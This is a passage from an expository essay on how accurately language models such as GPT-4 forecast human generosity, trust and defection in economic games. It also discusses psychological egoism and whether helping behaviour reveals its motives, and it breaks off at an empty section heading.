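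Because these are the models' own moves and not forecasts about people, they don't show whether the charitable error has persisted.

Studies in which models play these games show that a plausible average can conceal an odd set of choices. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a task in which human participants transferred anything from 0 to 30 cents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred 15 cents in every trial of one condition and nothing in every trial of the other. GPT-4o nearly always transferred 15 cents. A researcher who used such choices to represent a population might well get a reasonable average, but would miss the people who gave 5 cents or all 30.

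### Newer tests of prediction

The best-known recent work on forecasting experiments also used GPT-4, but to predict differences between experimental conditions rather than the level of generosity. For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had the model simulate a representative sample's answers in each condition, then compared the conditions to get a predicted effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working-paper version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues with slightly different totals, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Hewitt and colleagues add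 that accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, so the model's memory of published results can't explain the correlation.

A model can predict effects this well and still greatly overestimate how much people give, because an effect is a difference between two conditions. Suppose people give 20 per cent in one condition and 30 in another, and a model predicts 32 and 42. It predicts the 10-point effect exactly because its 12-point overestimates cancel out. GPT-4's forecasts for the six verbs show a similar but less exact pattern.

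Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. The models played participants in 12 published studies, one of which used both the dictator and the ultimatum game. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.3 for agreement with people on the size of effects, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For the money games, the researchers tested the hypothesis that people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Simulated participants could confirm this even if they gave far too much in both. Most of the ten models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest systems of 2026 might do better.

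Two other studies compare whole distributions of responses, which is closer to what a test of generosity needs. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model further on individual answers from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predicted distributions were 26 per cent closer to people's than the original model's were, and 13 per cent closer than GPT-4o's. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, gave simulated players a single trait drawn from records of earlier participants. This improved predicted distributions in bargaining and public-goods games, where the other players can act, but adding more traits did not clearly improve them further. Both studies suggest that showing a model what people have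 done can reduce its forecasting errors. But the distance between two distributions has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the original forecast was too charitable or too cynical.

None of these later studies reports how much money a newer model expects dictators to give, so they can't show whether GPT-4's charitable error has persisted, shrunk or reversed. The figure of −11.8 points should be cited only for GPT-4. Repeating the original test would be easy, since the instructions and observed means are available. Like the wallet question, it would need some unpublished results and several answers to each prompt.

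### How far a dictator's choice can stand for selfishness

Dictators who keep the money break no rule. The instructions for the envelope experiment invited them to take as many bills as they liked, and the recipient had no earlier claim to the money. Many people would call keeping everything ungenerous, but few would call it dishonest. So GPT-4's charitable error here is poor evidence of how it would forecast theft or lying, which harm a victim or break a rule. The wallet experiment showed that human forecasters can also be charitable about one situation and cynical about another.

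The sums are also small, such as $10, 16 euros or ten cents, and the dictators knew researchers would see the results even when the recipient could not identify them. People may be more or less generous with a month's wages in private. Most of the experiments come from Europe and the United States, with a few from Australia, India and Turkey. The appendix lists none from Africa, Latin America or East Asia.

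A model can predict the average gift exactly and still greatly overestimate or underestimate how many people are selfish. In one Indian experiment, GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would give an average of 27.5 per cent of the money. That average would arise if everyone gave 27.5 per cent, but also if 27.5 per cent of people gave everything and the rest gave nothing. Nobody would keep all the money in the first case, but nearly three quarters of people would in the second.

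## Predicting whether a partner will defect

In most dealings, unlike in the dictator game, both people make decisions, and each person's behavior depends partly on what they expect from the other. Researchers study such dealings mainly with the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game.

Players choose at the same time in a prisoner's dilemma and take turns in a trust game. In the trust game, the experimenter increases any money the first player (the sender) passes on, and the partner then shares the larger sum or keeps it all. The table gives the payoffs in dollars, with the first player's listed first. The trust game's amounts come from an experiment described in Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer's *Trust versus Rationality*, and the prisoner's dilemma is an illustration with matching amounts.

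| First player | Partner | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates (passes the money) | Cooperates (shares) | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Cooperates (passes the money) | Defects (keeps all) | 0, 15 | 0, 15 |
| Defects (keeps the money) | Cooperates | 15, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Defects (keeps the money) | Defects | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If the sender keeps the money, the trust game ends there, which is why its last two rows are the same.

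In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but if both defect they get $5 each instead of the $10 each they would have got if both had cooperated. In the trust game, a partner who cares only about money keeps all $15. A sender who foresees this sends nothing, and both players again end with $5.

### Greed and fear

A player may defect to take advantage of a cooperative partner (greed), or to avoid ending up with nothing if the partner defects (fear). If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, the average gain from defecting instead of cooperating is

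q × G + (1 − q) × F

where G is the extra money from defecting when the partner cooperates, and F is the extra money from defecting when the partner defects.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, G is 15 − 10 = 5 and F is 5 − 0 = 5, so defecting gains $5 whatever q is. For the sender in the trust game, G is 5 − 10 = −5 and F is 5. The gain from keeping the money is therefore 5 − 10q, which is positive only if fewer than half of partners would share. Fear gives the sender a financial reason to keep the money, but greed does not. The partner moves second and has nothing to fear from the sender, so the partner's only financial reason to keep the money is greed.

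Suppose 60 per cent of players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. They might all want the $15, or all fear getting nothing, and the count would be the same. A model that forecasts 60 per cent is right in both cases, and one that forecasts 80 per cent is 20 points too cynical in both. Neither forecast attributes a motive to anyone. Even in the trust game, the payoffs show only which financial reasons a player had, not what the player was thinking. A partner might keep the money out of greed, out of need, or after misreading the instructions.

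### Why there is no single rate of defection

Cooperation rates vary widely between prisoner's dilemma studies, and they also vary between trust game studies. Payoffs explain some of this variation. If the experimenter quadruples the sender's money and a trustworthy partner returns half, the sender doubles the stake, so sending pays on average when more than half of partners are trustworthy. If the experimenter triples the money instead, sending pays on average only when more than two thirds are.

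The circumstances also matter. As Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Heuristic Trust*, strangers typically play the trust game once and cannot communicate. Outside the laboratory, people often deal with each other again and can make promises, which tend to increase cooperation. People also trust members of their own group more than outsiders. Dunning and colleagues describe an experiment in which complete privacy reduced how often partners honoured trust, but not how often senders trusted them.

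People even respond differently to the same payoffs when researchers present them differently. In two unpublished studies, with 121 and 97 students, Dunning and colleagues had each student play the trust game in the table and a version in which both players chose at the same time. The second version was not a true prisoner's dilemma, because a player who chose the safe option got $5 whatever the partner did. In the trust game, 63 per cent of students in one study and 56 per cent in the other passed the money on, but only 31 and 36 per cent cooperated in the simultaneous version. The cooperation they expected from partners fell less, from 44 and 49 per cent to 39 and 34 per cent, so expectations explain only part of the difference. In pilot work, people likened the trust game to doing someone a favour and the prisoner's dilemma to poker and roulette.

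A forecast of defection therefore has to specify the population, the game and how it is played. Suppose a model correctly predicted that 37 per cent of the students in the larger study would withhold trust, then gave the same figure for the simultaneous version. The second forecast would be 32 percentage points too low, even though the students and the sums of money were the same.

### How far people misjudge their partners

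*Do people trust too much or too little?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2009) compared people's forecasts of what their partners would do with what the partners did. The sender had $5 in one study and €7.50 in the other, and could keep the money or pass it to a partner. If the sender passed it on, the experimenters quadrupled it, and the partner either split the total evenly or kept everything. Participants also estimated how many of their fellow participants would split the money if given the partner's role.

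| | Forecast to keep everything (%) | Kept everything (%) | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study with $5 | 55 | 21 | +34 |
| Study with €7.50 | 41 | 10 | +31 |

The forecasters made large cynical errors about a specific act by people from their own pool. The size of the error is less certain than its direction. In a later experiment at Cornell University, which Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) report in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, only 48 of 77 partners (62 per cent) chose to share. A forecast that 55 per cent would keep everything would have been 17 points too high for that group, about half the error in the table.

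Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues report in *Trust as a personal resource* that, on average across many such studies, roughly 75 per cent of partners honoured trust, and participants underestimated that figure by 20 to 30 points. They also ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers at an international bank. Every group underestimated trustworthiness by at least 15 per cent, so the error is evidently not confined to students. But most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, and how anonymous strangers behave with a few dollars may be a poor guide to whether someone will repay a business loan.

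### What feedback does to the error

*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) examined why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one with money. They made this error whether or not the researchers paid them for accurate estimates. Payment gives people a reason to think harder and to say what they believe, so the error probably isn't just carelessness or a wish to sound worldly.

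The researchers then varied what participants learned after each decision:

- Some received no feedback.
- Some learned what the person in the video had done, but only if they had trusted that person.
- Some learned it every time, whether they had trusted the person or not.

In a study that used 56 videos, 120 participants could risk €7.50 on each person shown, according to the psychologist Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*. They estimated that 52 per cent would share, but 80 per cent did, so they overestimated defection by 28 percentage points. Participants who received feedback every time raised their estimate to 71 per cent, which reduced the overestimate to 9 points, and they trusted about 70 per cent of the time. The other two groups did not correct their scepticism.

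Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that the bias "vanished" with full feedback. The original abstract claims only that feedback reduced it, and Dean's figures match the abstract.

The usual explanation is that people find out when they have trusted someone wrongly but not when they have distrusted someone wrongly. A person who refuses to lend money, for example, never learns that the borrower would have repaid it.

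A player can still estimate trustworthiness correctly without feedback from the partners they didn't trust. Suppose that 80 of 100 partners would share, and a player trusts 50 of them at random. About 40 will share, and a player who treats those 50 as a fair sample will estimate that 80 per cent of all partners would. The player goes wrong by assuming that the other 50 would have kept the money, which implies that only 40 of the 100 are trustworthy. The player can then take the high return rate among the chosen 50 as proof of good judgement. A player who trusts nobody gets no evidence at all. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend trusting others partly to learn about them.

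People may also underestimate trustworthiness out of caution. Fetchenhauer's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions the theory that they do so because misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced distrust. Caution could explain why people start out too pessimistic, and one-sided feedback could explain why they stay that way. The large improvement with full feedback suggests that caution alone does not determine the estimate.

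A language model might acquire the error from text by people who learned by choosing whom to trust and seeing what happened, even though the model does not usually learn that way itself. This is especially plausible if people write more about betrayals than about loans repaid on time. It is still a conjecture, and a model's errors are not always cynical, since GPT-4 overestimates how generous people are in the dictator game.

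### Trusting more than the forecast warrants

Participants in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's 2009 studies often trusted a partner even though they expected many partners not to share. On average, they predicted that 45 and 59 per cent of partners would share in the two studies, but said they would need a 62 and 75 per cent chance of winning to bet the same stake in a lottery with the same prizes. Comparing each person's forecast with that person's own minimum, the researchers calculated that only 30 per cent would have passed the money on if they had applied the same standard as in the lottery. Instead, 64 per cent did in one study and 56 per cent in the other.

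Dunning and colleagues think that people trust because they feel they ought to, since withholding the money would imply that the partner is dishonest. To test this, they had some partners decide by flipping a coin, so that the sender's choice no longer implied anything about the partner's character. Trust fell from 67 to 44 per cent, although the coin slightly improved the sender's odds. Participants also said that keeping the money was less rude when a coin would decide. Across several studies, the tension or guilt people expected to feel about withholding trust explained 13 per cent of the variation in their choices, while their expectation of a return explained 9 per cent.

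In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning told senders the true chance that their partner would share, which was 80 per cent for some and 46 per cent for others, and offered a lottery at the same odds. The proportion of participants who bet on the lottery was 77.5 per cent at the higher odds and 28.6 per cent at the lower odds. The odds had significantly less effect on trust, and at the lower odds people were more willing to trust a partner than to bet on the lottery.

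Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found the opposite in 2004. Their participants demanded a 54 per cent chance of meeting a trustworthy partner but only a 37 per cent chance of winning a lottery, apparently because being betrayed felt worse than losing by chance. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that the results differed because the participants were asked different questions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants named the odds they would accept, while Fetchenhauer and Dunning's had to accept or refuse a particular partner, and refusing is harder to do politely.

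Krueger and colleagues object that trusting others cannot be a general social norm. If it were, people who always trusted would be easy to exploit. Third parties would also punish people who refused to trust, and they don't. Krueger and colleagues argue that people facing this much uncertainty use simple rules, such as predicting that a partner will do what they themselves would do in the partner's place.

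This is a good objection to an enforced norm, but a weaker one to a private feeling of obligation, which can influence people even if no one punishes a refusal. Krueger and colleagues' alternative, that senders project their own honesty onto their partners, also leaves part of the puzzle unsolved. Projection should raise senders' forecasts, but they trust despite low forecasts. Krueger and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a norm makes people trust too much once other influences are taken into account.

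The puzzle also affects forecasts about senders. If a model had exact information about what the participants expected and how much risk they would accept, and predicted that they would act accordingly, it would forecast that 70 per cent would keep the money. Only 36 and 44 per cent did, so the errors would be +34 and +26 points. A forecast can therefore be right about what people believe and still be much too cynical, because it treats them as more calculating than they are.

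### Language models and human players

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare human cooperation data with language models' forecasts, the models' simulations of particular kinds of people, or the models' own play. Only the forecasts are direct evidence about cynicism. The forecasts in *Words or Deeds?* were nearly right on average but missed how the students adjusted to different partners.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, studied both forecasts and play in the centipede game, which resembles a series of trust decisions. Two players take turns over a pot that starts at 40 units and grows by 40 each turn. On each of up to six turns, the player can either pass or end the game by taking 75 per cent of the pot and leaving the rest to the other player. If nobody takes the money, both players get nothing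 in one version and split it equally in the other. The human results came from 164 people in the first version and 162 in the second.

The researchers gave eight models two kinds of prompt. One told the model that it was a participant and asked for its preferred action, and the other told it that it was an expert and asked what a participant would do. The wording made less difference than the choice of model, so each model's forecasts largely resembled its own play. The models may expect people to behave as they do, or they may have answered both questions in the same way.

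Three of the models (GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B) took the money with near certainty at most turns. As forecasts, these answers are too cynical for any turn where some people passed. GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-split version, a forecast that can err only by being too charitable. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took the money with certainty from the third turn onwards, so a finding about one version of a model may not apply even to a close successor.

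The average gap between the models' probabilities and people's was 32 points in the version that could end with nothing and 46 points in the equal-split version. These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the models' probabilities were higher or lower than people's. They also include the final turn of the version that could end with nothing, where taking the money is not selfish because it leaves both players better off than passing. A test of cynicism should exclude that turn.

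Saponara and colleagues then gave the models information about how much weight individual participants placed on other people's welfare. This reduced the gaps to 24 and 28 points, and the best combinations of model and prompt came within about 10 points. Even so, in the version that could end with nothing, choosing at random at every turn matched people better than all but two of the models. GPT-5.4 Mini was one of the best fits despite scoring below 23 per cent on a test of whether it understood the game, so a model can evidently match the human distribution closely without understanding the game well.

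In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate American Democrats and Republicans in trust games. They gave each simulated person a long life story and measured how much more money senders passed to members of their own party than to opponents. In one human study from 2019, the gap was 1.76 among Republicans and 2.11 among Democrats. Mistral-Small produced gaps of 2.00 and 1.49. The simulations reproduced some partisan gaps well and others less well, but a gap doesn't measure the overall level of trust, and the amount of money sent doesn't show how often the model expects partners to betray a sender.

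Moon and colleagues used models that had not yet been trained as assistants. They argue that this training weakens or removes negative traits in the people a model simulates. If they are right, an assistant may be too charitable because it can no longer simulate enough unpleasant people. However, they did not measure whether forecasts of defection were too high or too low.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested models' own play by having nine models replay a large human experiment, in which each person played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A player with a cooperating neighbour earned 7 units by cooperating and 10 by defecting. With a defecting neighbour, both choices earned nothing. In the notation above, G is 3 and F is 0, so a player could defect out of greed but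 had no money to protect by defecting.

The researchers ran all nine models on one network, then used Llama 4, the closest match to the human average, for the rest of the study. The table compares its average cooperation with people's. The standard deviations, in brackets, measure how much individuals differed.

| Network | People's cooperation (%) | Llama 4's cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, same neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
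| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Regular grid, changing neighbours | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

The model's averages were within 10 points of the human ones throughout, and the model also reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. The researchers chose this model as the best of nine, which makes the match less impressive, especially on the regular grid they used to choose it. In most cases, the model's players also varied much less than the human ones.

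The model's larger failure was in conditional cooperation, meaning how a player's choice depends on what others have just done. People's probability of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round, and also depended on whether the player had cooperated in that round. The model often reacted more sharply than people did. On the regular grid with fixed neighbours, its probability of cooperating after it had defected changed in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated, and its probabilities after cooperating were off by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random improved some of the comparisons but did not correct these errors.

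Predicting what a particular partner will do requires knowing how cooperation varies between people, as well as the average rate. If half of a population always cooperates and the other half never does, the average is 50 per cent, and a partner's last move is enough to predict their next one. The average is the same if everyone cooperates at random half the time, but then past behaviour doesn't help with prediction. A model can match the average in both cases and still give bad advice about whether to deal again with someone who has just defected.

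### When a forecast causes the defection it predicts

One might object that a cynical forecast can make itself true. Someone who expects betrayal may treat a partner with suspicion, and the partner may defect in response. Researchers who then counted the defection as evidence for the forecast would be overlooking that the forecast had caused it.

Some evidence supports this mechanism. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite research in which people felt hurt and angry when others did not trust them. They also cite a four-year study of nearly 20,000 Americans, in which cynical beliefs predicted later disrespectful treatment and disrespectful treatment predicted more cynicism. Because the study did not manipulate people's beliefs, it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be.

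In a trust game played once, a sender who believes a forecast that the partner will defect keeps the money, so the partner never gets to choose and the forecast goes untested. In a repeated game, the sender's distrust can provoke real defections. For example, a partner who plays tit for tat copies the other player's last move, and so will defect against a suspicious sender but would have cooperated with a trusting one.

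A forecast of defection can itself cause defection. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring forecasts on people who never saw them and whose partners did not act on them. Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of partners will defect. If 30 per cent defect in a group that knows nothing of the forecast, the signed error is +30 percentage points. If 55 per cent defect in a group that receives the forecast and acts on it, the error is only +5, even though the model had no better information about that group. Researchers could measure the forecast's influence separately by randomly choosing which groups receive it and comparing their defection rates.

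The partners in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's Cornell experiment decided anonymously whether they would share. They did so a few weeks before the senders chose, so the senders' beliefs could not affect the partners' decisions. But the partners decided on the assumption that a sender had already trusted them. Their rate of sharing is therefore the right one for judging a forecast about partners who have been trusted, but it could be too high for partners who have just been treated with suspicion.

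Charitable forecasts need the same precaution. If a model predicts that nearly everyone will cooperate, and players who believe it treat each other well, cooperation may rise towards the forecast. That may be a good reason for an adviser to publish the forecast, but its accuracy should still be judged on people who did not know about it.

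## Why an act seldom reveals its motive

Researchers can score a forecast of defection by counting the partners who defect, but counting the people who help does not show why they helped. Those who believe in altruism and those who deny it agree that people often help each other but disagree about why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same observations fit two or more explanations equally well.

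### Giving in public and in private

Suppose that each person has exactly one motive for helping. The rate of help in a situation is then a sum over all the motives:

P(help | situation) = sum of P(motive) × P(help | motive, situation)

Each term multiplies the share of people who have a motive by the chance that it leads them to help in that situation.

For an invented example, take a large office that collects money for a sick colleague. Some employees care about the colleague, and the rest care only about their own reputation. The organiser carries a box from desk to desk, and 90 per cent of each group give. If c is the share of employees who care, the overall rate is

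0.9c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9

The c cancels out, so a rate of 90 per cent is consistent with an office full of kind people, an office full of people worried about their image, and any mixture of the two. A larger office would give a more precise estimate of the rate but no information about c.

The organiser then holds a second collection online, where donors are anonymous. Again, 90 per cent of the caring employees give, but only 20 per cent of the others do (perhaps they doubt that the site is really anonymous). The rate is now

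0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.7c

If 62 per cent of employees give, c is (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.6, so 60 per cent of the office cares about the colleague.

That figure is a share of all employees, whereas motive cynicism concerns only those who did the good act. Out of every 100 employees, 54 give online because they care and 8 give online for their reputation, so the selfish share of online donors is 8 out of 62, or 13 per cent. When the same office collects at the desks, 54 give because they care and 36 for their reputation, so the selfish share is 40 per cent. A model that attributed 40 per cent of gifts to reputation would be right about donations at the desks, but its estimate would be about three times the true share for online donations.

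The calculation relies on the figures of 90 and 20 per cent, which nobody counted. If 40 per cent of the reputation-seekers gave online, the same result would imply that only 44 per cent of the office cares. To measure the true figure, the organiser would have to know already who the reputation-seekers are. Adding more situations doesn't remove the difficulty, because each one supplies a single new observed rate and a new unknown chance for every motive. At some point the organiser has to assume something about how a motive works, for example that people who care give just as often when nobody is watching. (The assumptions can at least turn out to be wrong. If only 15 per cent of a large office gave online, no value of c between 0 and 1 would fit.)

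Now suppose that some employees give to avoid feeling guilty. Guilt doesn't need an audience, so 90 per cent of this group also give online. With g for their share and r for the share who seek reputation, the online rate is

0.9c + 0.9g + 0.2r = 0.62

Since the three shares add up to 1, c + g = 0.6. The 60 per cent now covers care and guilt together, so the share who care could be anything from 0 to 60 per cent, even though the office and the count are the same. The earlier answer was correct only if there were no possible motives besides care and reputation. Others could be added too, such as habit or a belief that God rewards generosity.

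### Whether every motive is self-interested

People who think that all kindness is selfish at bottom often explain private kindness as a way to avoid guilt. Their view is psychological egoism, the thesis that every ultimate motive is self-interested. Stavrova and Ehlebracht's stronger definition of cynicism describes the same belief. Egoists accept that the employees want their colleague to be comfortable, but hold that this desire is only instrumental, a means to something the employees want for themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of someone who returns a wallet only to avoid feeling guilty about keeping it. Egoists can explain in the same way why a hotel clerk emails the owner when nobody would have noticed if the clerk had kept the wallet.

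Few major philosophers have explicitly held egoism. Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham are the usual examples, and neither offered much argument for it. Because egoism is a claim about all ultimate desires, a single exception would refute it, even a desire that has nothing to do with anyone's good. Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants, for its own sake, a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral. If such a man exists, egoism is false, though altruism may be false too.

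Malice is a more ordinary counterexample to egoism. In *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), Butler observed that people rush into certain ruin to destroy an enemy as well as to save a friend, and he considered both acts equally disinterested. So the selfish and hostile motives in the definition of motive cynicism belong to different theories, and a model that describes people as spiteful for the sake of spite contradicts egoism.

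One argument for egoism starts from the fact that all my desires are mine. When I satisfy one, the pleasure is mine too, so I seem always to act for myself. Butler replied that people do not use words this way. If they did, they would need new words to distinguish acting from a cool calculation of advantage from acting out of friendship or revenge in a way that greatly harms oneself. Feinberg (1978) argues in *Psychological Egoism* that the egoist's premise, that every voluntary act comes from the agent's own motive, is a tautology and so can't imply what kind of motive it is. Whether an act is selfish depends on what the motive aims at, not on whose motive it is.

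Butler's best-known argument is that people can't want only pleasure, because getting pleasure from a thing depends on first wanting the thing itself. Eating food is more enjoyable than swallowing a stone, he wrote, because people have an appetite for food and none for stones.

Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln had just told a fellow passenger that all good deeds are selfish when he stopped their coach to rescue some drowning piglets. When challenged, he said he had done it for his own peace of mind, because the sow's distress would have bothered him all day. Feinberg answers that the rescue could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about the pigs for their own sake.

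The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson reject this argument in their book *Unto Others* (1998), although they are not egoists. Butler shows that a desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, but an egoist can reply that an ultimate desire for pleasure produced the desire for food. The pleasure of eating would look the same either way. Similarly, the squealing might have ruined Lincoln's peace of mind even if he cared nothing for the pigs, just as a car alarm can disturb someone who cares nothing for the car. Butler's argument does refute the common inference that a helper who felt good afterwards must have had a selfish motive, but egoism doesn't depend on that inference.

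Sober and Wilson's own argument relies on evolution. Children survive only if their parents look after them reliably, so natural selection should have favoured whatever motive produces the most reliable care. A parent who seeks only pleasure will help only if the child's distress causes the parent pain and the parent believes that helping is the best way to relieve it. Either condition can fail. A parent who wants the child to do well for the child's own sake needs fewer beliefs in order to help, and a parent with both kinds of motive can still act on one if the other fails.

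The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) lists several weaknesses in this argument, many of which also appear in Stich, Doris and Roedder's *Altruism*. Natural selection does not always supply back-ups, since people have only one liver. It also often relies on feelings to produce action, as when fear makes people run from danger. The most serious problem is that a direct desire may be weak. If the pleasure-seeking mechanism has three steps that each work 95 per cent of the time, it produces care about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A direct desire that overcomes tiredness and hunger only 80 per cent of the time would be less reliable. Without an estimate of how strong the direct desire is, nobody can say which mechanism is more reliable. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that some parents have altruistic motives towards their children, which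 is enough to refute egoism but is very little evidence about the motives of hotel clerks who return strangers' wallets.

### Predicting an act and redescribing it

Some forms of egoism make predictions, while others only redescribe what people have already done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. An egoist may say that the soldier could not have lived with the guilt of doing nothing. This could be true of some soldiers, but there is no reason to think it is true of all. Guilt may also presuppose that the soldier wanted to do the right thing for its own sake, which would make it an odd example of a selfish motive.

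The egoist may answer that the soldier did what he most wanted, so he was acting in his own interest. This makes egoism true by definition. It also makes the soldier as selfish as one who pushes a comrade onto the grenade to save himself, since both did what they most wanted. *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"* (2013) summarises Feinberg's diagnosis that "selfish" has come to mean no more than "motivated". Anyone who adopted this meaning would still need separate terms for selfish acts that aim at other people's good and those that aim at the agent's own.

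Feinberg suspected that egoists would accept no behaviour as evidence against their view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is unfair, because egoists can say exactly what would refute them: an ultimate desire that isn't egoistic. It adds that altruists have the same problem, since their claim that people have both kinds of motive also fits almost any behaviour. This is a good defence of egoism as a meaningful thesis, but it is less useful to someone who has a table of donations and needs to know how a non-egoistic ultimate desire would show up in the figures.

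In the office collection, an egoist makes a prediction by fixing P(help | motive, situation) before anyone counts. An egoist who says that everyone gives for reputation must predict that 20 per cent will give online, and the actual 62 per cent refutes that claim. The egoist can then add guilt as a motive, which is legitimate if it leads to a new prediction, for example that fewer people will give when they have a good excuse not to, since an excuse reduces guilt. The psychologist Daniel Batson tested predictions of this kind. But if the egoist responds to every failed prediction by adding another hidden reward, they are choosing the probabilities to match the count, and no count could refute the theory.

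The same test applies to a language model that explains good acts. If the model attributes the online gifts to reputation, a researcher can ask it in a separate conversation how many employees would give anonymously if they cared only about reputation. An answer of 62 per cent would suggest that the explanation adds no information beyond the count.

Some egoists fall back on a weaker claim. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and mostly do so when the sacrifice is small and the benefit to others large, or when friends, family or favourite causes benefit. This view allows exceptions, so the soldier example doesn't refute it, and it isn't true by definition. It resembles Hanson's graded cynicism and is a more plausible opinion for a model to hold than the universal thesis. It is also harder to test than it appears. People may well give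 more often when the sacrifice is small, but that would also be true if they only wanted to relieve mild guilt.

### When there is more than one motive

The calculation so far assigns each employee a single motive, but people often have several. Suppose an employee gives when the combined strength of care and reputation is at least 5, and anonymity reduces the strength of reputation to zero. Real motives have no such units, and the numbers only illustrate the logic.

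| Employee | Care | Reputation | Gives at the desk | Gives online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | yes | yes |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| Dan | 1 | 6 | yes | no |

An observer who judged by the online collection would conclude that Ana gives out of care, while Ben and Dan give for reputation. But reputation alone would have been enough to make Ana give at the desk. Ben would not have given there without his concern for the colleague, and Dan would have given there with no concern at all. The online collection shows for whom care is sufficient, but not why each person gave at the desk, and Ana and Ben may have had no single motive for doing so.

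This also makes it hard to measure how much behaviour low motives explain. One natural method is to remove a motive and see whether the gift disappears. Ana still gives if either motive is removed, so by this method neither explains anything. Ben gives nothing if either is removed, so each explains the whole gift and the total is 200 per cent. Other methods would divide the credit equally, but that is a convention the researcher chooses, not a fact about Ana or Ben. A model that describes Ben's gift as selfish and one that describes it as kind may still predict the same behaviour from him in every situation.

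Motives can also change while the act stays the same. A child may share toys for praise and, as an adult, share because other people are in need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a selfish origin doesn't make the adult's desire selfish. To show that the adult still shares only as a means to personal benefit, an egoist would need evidence that the desire to share fades once the benefit is gone, and no general evidence of this has appeared.

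### What people say about their own motives

Asking the employees why they gave may not settle the question, even if they answer honestly. Ana could truthfully say that she wanted to help her colleague whether she wanted this for its own sake or to keep her conscience clear. People may also conceal a motive that makes them look bad or, as Neumann and Zaki argue, exaggerate their self-interest to avoid looking naive.

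Sincere people can also be mistaken about their own motives. The best-known evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices and often explain themselves with plausible theories, much as an outside observer would.

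Later critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that psychologists should ask when, not whether, people can report accurately on their mental processes. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they are attending to at the time, but that their reports become unreliable when they have to reconstruct or infer their reasons later. The stockings are also an unusual case, because hardly anyone would think of an item's position on a table as a reason to choose it. Someone who gives money while thinking about the boss at the next desk may be fully aware of that motive.

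Self-reports are therefore weak evidence, though they are better when people give them promptly, privately and with nothing to gain. They don't favour either side in the dispute over egoism. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson wrote in 1725 that an honest farmer will tell you he loves his children without any thought of his own good, while some modern egoists report finding only self-interested motives when they look inward. Hanson notes that a cynic can accept that high motives fill people's conscious thoughts and still claim that low motives better explain their overall pattern of behaviour. That claim is reasonable if the cynic predicts the pattern in advance.

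### When the evidence for a motive is strong

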